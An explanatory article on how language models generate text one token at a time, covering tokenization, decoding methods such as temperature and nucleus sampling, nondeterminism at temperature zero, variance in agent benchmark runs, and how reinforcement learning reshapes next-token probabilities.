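# Next-token prediction and the behaviour of language-model agents

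## How a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Ordinary software around the model picks one of those pieces, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps in a loop. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. Agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks such as fixing a bug in a program. Their plans, their commands to other software and their decisions to stop are all produced by the same loop.

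People disagree about how much follows from this. Some critics hold that a system that only predicts the next word cannot plan, or that its small mistakes must accumulate over a long task. Defenders reply that predicting the next word well can require a lot of knowledge, and that such a loop can produce any text. Both sides have a point, but it is hard to judge how far either point goes without knowing what the loop does.

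### Tokens and context

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, but punctuation marks and special markers, such as one for the end of a text, are tokens too. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Never" stays whole, "tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and the rarer "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na".

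A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Developers usually build it by byte-pair encoding, a method first used to compress files. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new entry, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. On real text, this procedure makes most common words single tokens.

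OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The vocabulary starts from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of from letters, so the model can handle any string. OLMo 2 1B, a more recent small model, has 100,278 tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that each token covers 4.79 characters of web text on average.

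Inside the model, each token is a number, its place in the list. The network receives "echidna" as three numbers rather than as letters.

The context is everything the model conditions on when it produces the next token. In a chat, it consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any part of the current answer already produced. Its maximum length is 1,024 tokens (four to five thousand characters) for GPT-2 and 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each prediction depends only on the context and the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

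### One pass, then another

Raschka, a machine-learning educator, follows a single step from the prompt "Every effort moves you". First, a program called a tokenizer turns the prompt into token numbers. The model then looks up a vector for each number, which is a list of values learned for that token during training. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 values. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in that model), and each layer updates every vector using the ones before it in the text. Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer. At the end, the model converts the vectors into scores.

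The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, so GPT-2 returns 50,257 logits for the position after "you". The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. In Williamson's example, the distribution for a vocabulary of only three tokens might be (0.01, 0.1, 0.89), which means the third token is very likely to come next and the first very unlikely. The network computes a distribution at every position in the prompt, but generating new text requires only the last one.

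Once the network has computed the probabilities, a separate rule chooses the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the rule picks a comma. The software appends the comma's number to the sequence, and the next pass runs on "Every effort moves you" followed by the comma. The comma enters that pass in the same form as the words the user typed, and it stays in the sequence unless outside software removes it. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token, the text reaches a maximum length, or a rule in the application stops it.

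The model generates tokens one at a time, because it needs token 50 before it can compute the distribution for token 51. Software can store intermediate results from earlier passes to avoid repeating work, but the model still has to generate the tokens in order. The network can process a prompt's tokens together because they all exist already. According to Williamson, this is why companies typically charge much less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

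### The chain rule

A model that only supplies probabilities for one token at a time also fixes a probability for every whole text. The link is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". In words, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, with each factor conditioned on everything before it. Take the three-token sentence "Dogs bark." with invented numbers:

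| Context | Next token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Dogs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dogs | bark | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Dogs bark | . | 0.5 | 0.003 |

So a model with these probabilities, drawing its tokens at random, would open with this sentence about three times in a thousand.

The rule also works backwards, so next-token probabilities can be calculated from the probabilities of whole texts. If all the possible texts that begin "Dogs bark" have a total probability of 0.006, and those that begin "Dogs bark." with the full stop have a total of 0.003, then dividing the second total by the first gives 0.5, the next-token probability in the last row. The same division works after any opening that can occur. Any distribution over texts, whatever produced it, can therefore be rewritten as a next-token predictor, and running that predictor in the loop reproduces the original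 distribution exactly.

A distribution over text can be factorised from left to right whatever process produced the text. This holds even if a novelist chooses the murderer before writing page one. The plan affects the probabilities of the early clues, and the distribution over the resulting novels still factorises in the same way. Producing text one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out planning.

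Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the tempting defence of next-token prediction, but answer that it concerns only what such a predictor could represent, given enough memory and computation. It doesn't show that training will find the right predictor, or that a network of a given size could compute it. For example, there is a correct next token after "the smallest prime factor of N is", where N is a number three hundred digits long, but finding it may take far more arithmetic than one pass through the network performs.

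Williamson uses a gentler example to argue the opposite. He hides one symbol in a proof from a well-known algebraic geometry textbook. Any mathematician can guess that the symbol names a point, but a reader has to understand the geometry and the previous page to know which point. Williamson concludes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". That seems right about proofs like this one, if "understanding" means being able to work out the answer. But the example doesn't establish how good a particular model is. A model can do well on average and still miss the hard tokens, because most tokens are much easier than this one.

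### From Shannon to GPT

An early version of this loop appears in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which treats a source of text as emitting one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols before. The paper gives a series of samples to show how close this process can come to English. Choosing each letter based on the two before it produces strings like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT", while the sample in which each word depends on the previous one includes "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

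Shannon generated text using only books. He opened one at random, picked a word and wrote it down. He then opened another page, read until he found that word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He repeated the search with each new word. This is autoregressive generation with a context of one word. Shannon didn't use a longer context because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

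Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon used people instead of books. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject got 89 right, and most of the misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible. When subjects could see the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100, while always guessing the most common symbol, the space, would be right about 18 times. From such counts Shannon estimated that each letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information once a reader knows the previous hundred. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a random choice among 27 symbols would carry almost five bits.

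Scheibner and colleagues repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models. With 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within Shannon's bounds. The models kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters, far more than Shannon tested with people. Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and improvement on it seemed to level off sooner.

In the decades between Shannon and these models, researchers predicted text by counting word sequences. An n-gram model is a table of how often each word follows each combination of the last few words, usually the last two. Many possible combinations never appear in the text being counted, even if that text is the whole internet. Williamson notes that a Google search found no instance of "tickled an echidna". A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and no collection of text contains more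 than a tiny fraction of them. When a combination was missing, n-gram models used counts for shorter ones, in effect joining short fragments that had been counted before.

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the table with a neural network that learned a vector for each word while learning to make predictions. Words with similar uses ended up with similar vectors. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", the network could therefore give a decent probability to "A dog was running in a room", which was not in its training data. It output one score for each word in the vocabulary, as today's models still do.

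The GPT series added evidence that training on this single objective also gives a model other abilities. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "trained simply to predict the next word" of 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford and colleagues then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. They reasoned that a task can be written out as text. For example, a page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English demonstrates translation, and a model has to learn some of the skill to predict such pages well. On a test of answering questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using any of the test's 127,000 or so training examples. OpenAI called GPT-2's abilities on these tasks rudimentary.

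### From model to agent

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token of existing text. This kind of training, called pretraining, is now only the first stage. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text in the manner of its training data, so according to Williamson it is about as likely to insult, lie or produce gibberish as the corresponding part of the internet. The later stages, called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

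An agent is a language model running in a loop, where some of its output triggers actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and the results go back into its context. The harness is the ordinary software that runs this loop, carries out the actions and controls what stays in the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" more narrowly for the decision-making part, meaning the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. It makes this distinction because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so people can easily mistake the harness's strengths or faults for the model's.

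"Next-token prediction" can therefore mean two things. One is how a model runs, producing a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. The other is a way of training a model on existing text, in which it predicts each token from the true preceding text rather than from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that much of the debate goes wrong by conflating the two, which are also separate in practice. Scheibner's models predicted thousands of pages without generating any text. An agent trained with reinforcement learning still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer simply an estimate of how some web page would continue.

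The difference matters most when something fails. If a model has learned good probabilities but an unlucky token leads it into an error, a harness that checks the work and backs up can rescue the attempt. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that checking and backing up won't get a good plan out of a model if training never produced good probabilities.

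## How a token is chosen from the distribution

Decoding is the step from the logits to a single chosen token. Changing the decoding rule requires no retraining, but it can determine whether an agent ever takes an unlikely action.

### Softmax and temperature

Suppose an agent is tidying a folder of files, and the next word it writes will name its next action: "read", "edit", "stop" or "delete". Assume that each word is one token and that all other tokens score too low to matter. The model gives the four words logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function, with a setting called temperature, turns these into probabilities:

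pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 31.2, so the probability of "read" is 20.1 / 31.2, or 0.64.

| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
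|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| edit | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| stop | 1 | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| delete | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The software draws a word by generating a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.64 gives "read", one between 0.64 and 0.88 gives "edit", and one above about 0.97 gives "delete".

Temperature changes the ratios between the words' probabilities but not their ranking. If "read" is 20 times as likely as "delete" at a temperature of 1, it is 400 times as likely at 0.5 and about 4.5 times as likely at 2.

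These gaps matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers one question, because an agent makes many choices, and an action that is very unlikely at a single step can be likely over a whole run. At a temperature of 1, "delete" has a probability of 0.032. If the agent faced this choice 50 times independently, the probability of drawing "delete" at least once would be 1 − (1 − 0.032)⁵⁰, or about 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5 it would be about 0.10, and at 2 it would be over 0.99. Real decisions aren't independent, since each action changes the context and therefore the next logits.

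### Greedy decoding and cutting off the tail

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. In the example, it picks "read" 50 times out of 50. Developers usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, and dividing by zero is undefined, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls toward zero, so software treats zero as an instruction to take the top token.

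Greedy decoding never picks "delete" here, but it also never picks "edit", which has almost a quarter of the probability. It can also miss the most probable longer text, because it picks each token using only that token's probability. Suppose the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "read" and 0.9 after "edit". By the chain rule, the text starting with "edit" then has a probability of 0.24 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22, against 0.64 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19 for the one starting with "read".

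Drawing from the full distribution sometimes selects a bad token, because softmax gives every token some probability. If 50,000 bad tokens have a probability of one in a million each, together they have 5%, and a draw will land on one of them about once every 20 tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that, compared with human writing, always picking likely words produced text that was too predictable and lacked variety, while unrestricted sampling produced text that was much less probable.

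Most decoding rules therefore discard the least likely tokens, rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, and draw one at random. They differ in where they set the cutoff.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it keeps "read" and "edit", whose probabilities are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. A fixed k works poorly because the number of sensible continuations varies a lot. For example, k = 40 would include many bad tokens after "The capital of France is", which has very few sensible continuations, but would exclude good ones after "My favourite food is", which may have hundreds.

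*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p. With p = 0.9, "read" and "edit" reach only 0.88, so the rule also keeps "stop" and cuts "delete". The number of tokens kept varies with the context, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced the method, put the usual range at one to a thousand.

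The settings also interact. If the software applies a temperature of 2 before top-p, the probabilities of the first three words add up to 0.898, just short of the 0.9 cutoff, so "delete" stays in.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) describes min-p sampling, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If min-p is 0.1 and the most likely token, "read", has a probability of 0.64, the threshold is 0.064, so "stop" passes with 0.087 and "delete" fails with 0.032. The difference from top-p is easiest to see when many tokens are equally likely. With a thousand such tokens, min-p keeps them all, but top-p at 0.9 discards about a hundred.

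*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives some theoretical support for these cuts. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in that place in the language being modelled. Roughly, a model gives impossible tokens a little probability by mistake, and a high enough threshold removes them all. But the guarantee doesn't rule out "delete", because people do write it. These rules cut "delete" in the example because it is unlikely. If the model had given it a logit of 2.5, all of them except greedy decoding and a very strict cut would have kept it, whether or not the files mattered.

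### Forbidding tokens outright

Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a rule, however likely they are. Before each draw, a program works out which tokens the rule allows and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get a probability of zero.

Programs usually restrict which tokens can be chosen so that other software can read the output. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) uses the example of JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data. A JSON object has to start with an opening brace, so the program first blocks every token that doesn't fit. After the brace, it allows the start of a name in quotation marks, for example, but not a stray word. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop. The program updates its record of the text so far, computes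 the list of allowed tokens, applies it to the model's scores and draws a token. It repeats these steps until it draws the end-of-text token.

Checking a whole vocabulary against a complicated grammar at every step used to be slow. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, did most of the computation in advance and produced the list of allowed tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages. Overall, generation was almost as fast as unconstrained decoding.

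For agents, the main use is the tool call, which is text that the harness executes as a command. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to turn on a "strict" option so that a call matches its schema, the developer's list of required fields and the type of value each takes. The same guide explains that developers can no longer force Fable 5.1 to call a tool, so the model may still answer without making a call even when the option is on.

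Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an output but not its truth. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a valid database query may be the wrong query, and that JSON matching its schema may contain false statements. If a schema only requires a file path to be a string, the path of a file that doesn't exist will pass. Banning a word also doesn't prevent the action it names, since an agent that can't write "delete" can still "edit" a file until it is empty. The format can fail too, if the output reaches its length limit before the closing brace.

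A badly chosen constraint can also make a bad option more likely. Suppose a developer allows only "stop" and "delete". This removes the two most likely words, so rescaling raises "delete" from 3% to 27% and gives "stop" the remaining 73%.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes generation faster without changing the distribution. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the drafted tokens already exist, like the tokens of a prompt.

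The checking rule compares the two models' probabilities. Suppose the small model gives "read", "edit", "stop" and "delete" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The software always accepts a drafted "read", because the large model gives it a higher probability than the small one does. It accepts a drafted "delete" only 30% of the time, the ratio of 0.03 to 0.1, so "delete" comes out 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, which matches the large model. By the same rule, "edit" comes out 24% of the time and "stop" 9%. The software rejects the draft in the remaining 14% of cases and draws instead from the words that the small model proposed too rarely. Here the only such word is "read", which rises from 50% to 64%.

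Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this method to make a large translation and text-processing model run two to three times faster. The gain depends on how often drafted tokens are accepted. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the software discards everything drafted after the first rejection. According to a formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), if the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields about 3.7 tokens on average.

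### What current models allow

Developers used to set temperature and top-p for almost any model, but the leading companies have largely withdrawn these controls from their reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, from November 2025, strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematics. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, Google's software ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and the company said that future generations would return an error instead. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* again tells developers to remove these settings.

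OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set reasoning effort to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the three sampling settings, as the software developer Simon Willison noted from its release documents. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. Some older models still accept changes to these settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 state that text generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with changed settings may lack the company's hidden watermark.

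Developers can usually adjust how much reasoning the model does instead. Google also advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. This changes the context, and therefore the logits, but not the decoding rule. So a developer worried about GPT-6 Astra choosing "delete" can't lower the temperature to 0.5, but can improve the instructions or have the harness refuse the command.

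People who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still choose the temperature themselves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three such models as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. It compared a temperature of zero with the developers' recommendations, which were 0.2 for Devstral-2, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. For Devstral-2 the difference was negligible, with 63.5% solved at the recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero. A lower temperature makes rare mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help when the most likely token is a mistake.

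### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical output

Greedy decoding can often produce different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traced this to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the machine rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

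Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the varying order isn't caused by graphics chips running thousands of calculations at once. Many engineers had thought it was, because those calculations may finish in any sequence. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on how many requests are in the batch. The server may therefore add up the numbers for one person's request in a different order when it is busy than when it is quiet, which changes the last digits of the logits.

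Rounding error usually doesn't change which token is chosen. In the four-word example, the logit for "read" is a whole point higher than the logit for "edit", a gap far larger than any plausible rounding error. But if the logits were 3.0001 and 3.0000, a tiny change could put "edit" first. A long text contains many such near-ties, and once rounding changes the token chosen at one of them, the model predicts every later token from a different context.

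Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 shared the same first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Rewriting three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 texts identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

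Repeatable output can still be wrong, because a system that always chooses the most probable token will repeat the same error whenever that token is wrong. An agent's runs can also differ for reasons outside the model, for example when a web search returns new results.

### How much identical runs of an agent differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their three models ten times on all 500 problems, for every combination of two harnesses and two temperatures, making 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores from ten identical attempts differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single score tends to fall from the average, was typically 1.5 points.

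A score averaged over 500 problems can vary by only a few points between runs even when the outcomes of many individual problems change. If 225 of the problems were fair coin tosses and the outcome of the rest never changed, the score would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The measured results for individual problems fit this. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview had an average score of 34.4%. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

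Other benchmarks show the same pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) includes five runs of a mid-range model on 32 coding scenarios, all with the same setup. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* used this model because it was unsteady enough to expose variation, so a stronger one might vary less. On a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although each run started with the software in the same state.

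Temperature zero doesn't remove this variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, two runs at temperature zero made their first attempt at each of 980 tasks under identical conditions, and 113 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero mostly made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in a run that may last for thousands of tokens. In one harness, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's scores rose from 0.7 points to 1.2 at temperature zero.

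Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording. That is plausible, but the runs could also have diverged at many later points, and one pair can't show how much the first difference mattered.

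This makes agents harder to compare than it seems from rankings. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A comparison on a single task can take more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of coding agent and model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In comparisons of two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

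Some of the variation comes from the test itself. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores agents on how much they speed up existing programs. Across complete runs, the scores of two models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Rescoring the finished programs without rerunning the agents showed that measurement noise could account for roughly a third of the variance. That share is very uncertain because each model had only three runs.

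How much results vary between runs also depends on the type of task. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar from run to run. On one problem, a large improvement depended on finding a non-obvious way to restate the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs.

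## What training makes the distribution represent

Training determines the probabilities from which decoding chooses each token. After pretraining, these probabilities estimate how existing text continues. Reinforcement learning then changes some of them according to how well the model's own outputs score, so a token can become likely because it tends to lead to high scores, even if people rarely write it.

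### The pretraining loss

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to each token of an existing text, using only the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p(true next token), and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

In the earlier example, "Dogs bark.", the three tokens had probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5. Their negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 1.20 and 0.69, which average 1.94. If an adjustment doubles the probability of "bark" to 0.6, its term falls to 0.51 and the average falls to 1.71. A true token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability is near 1, and a lot if its probability is near 0.

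The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that in the training data "bark" follows "Dogs" 70% of the time and "sleep" follows it the other 30%. A model that gives "bark" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 after "Dogs". An overconfident model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and one that splits the probability evenly has a loss of 0.69.

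A base model estimates how text continues, including any mistakes it is likely to contain. If 30% of the pages that raise some question answer it with a popular myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 30%. A page that reads like a textbook is less likely to contain the myth than a forum post is, so a good predictor adjusts the probability to the context. Using such clues also lets a base model write in the manner of different characters.

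### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where it would have written something else. For example, a model might give "are" a probability of 0.6 after "Dogs" and "bark" a probability of 0.3. It would probably write "are" when generating text. But if the training text begins "Dogs bark", the software records the loss for "bark" and the model predicts the next token from "Dogs bark".

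Teacher forcing makes training fast because the network can process a whole text in one pass, as it does with a prompt. It can also lead the network to learn the wrong method, as in a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed.

When the model runs, its context contains its own tokens, some of which may be mistakes. This mismatch between training on text from a dataset and running on the model's own text is called exposure bias. For example, a model trained on a million programs with consistent variable names may misspell a name in its own program, and it then has to continue from a kind of context it has rarely seen. Nie (2026) points out in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that training on a fixed set of texts doesn't explicitly teach a model to recover from what it has already written.

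Exposure bias wouldn't matter for a perfect predictor. If a model's next-token probabilities were exactly right, the chain rule implies that sampling from it would produce only contexts that occur in real text. Real models sometimes sample a bad token, which can lead them into contexts where training gave little guidance.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates itself. One round works like this:

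1. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several complete answers. For an agent, each "answer" is a whole run, including its commands.
2. A reward function scores each one. A program might give 1 point if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the better answers become more likely in the contexts where they appeared, and those of the worse answers less likely.
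5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, scores a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer out of four is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. The tokens of any pointless remark or harmless mistake in the correct answer get +1.73 too. If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

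Training of this kind, where a program can check the result, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For tasks that a program can't check, developers can use a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Many versions of the method also penalise the model being trained if its output distribution moves too far from the one it started with.

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes pretraining and reinforcement learning as short programs that look almost the same. Both go through a text token by token and adjust each token's probability. Pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely because the model tried it and the whole attempt scored well.

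The output is still a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but it now serves as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and a context one token longer as the result.

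When an agent is tidying a folder, a pretrained model's probability of 0.03 for "delete" estimates how often similar text continues with that word. If later training gives low scores to runs that delete files, the probability might fall to 0.0001. It would then no longer match how often people write "delete" in similar text, which hasn't changed.

### Which contexts the model reaches

Changing one token's probability also changes which contexts are likely to come later. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates whether the model reaches a useful context from whether it chooses a good token once it is there. For example, an agent might fix bugs well after reading the output of a failing test but seldom run the test. Training it to run the test more often would improve its results, even if the way it writes fixes stayed the same.

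Nie tested a related idea on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nie first fine-tuned it on school mathematics so aggressively that its accuracy on such problems fell from 44.8% to 42.0%, and its scores on two tests of other knowledge also fell. Nie then used the damaged model as a teacher. A student model wrote the start of an answer, the teacher briefly continued it, and the student learned from the continuation. The student scored 46.6% in mathematics and also beat its teacher on the other two tests.

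Nie's explanation is that the teacher could still continue a good opening well but tended to write bad openings itself. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one experiment with one small model. The student also scored slightly below the original base model on both of the other tests, so it mostly avoided the teacher's damage and gained little.

### How many tokens reinforcement learning changes

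*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares, token by token, Alibaba's open-weight base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One version was trained with the SimpleRL recipe and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes and produces the stronger model. The test problems came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

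The researchers took answers written by each trained model and ran the base model on the same contexts. SimpleRL's next-token distribution was almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO's was at more than 83%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions.

The changes were larger on average at the start of an answer, where the model settles on an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. The probabilities of numbers and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same, while many of the changed tokens were common words or words used in reasoning. The word alone didn't determine whether the distribution changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, yet the two distributions barely differed at most of its appearances.

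The researchers then swapped tokens between the models. One model wrote the answer, and the other supplied the token wherever their distributions differed by more than a set amount. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME problems, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
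|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and a similar number of base-model tokens removed SimpleRL's advantage. On the 2025 problems, about 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The base model's tokens usually looked reasonable to a reader, even when they led to wrong answers.

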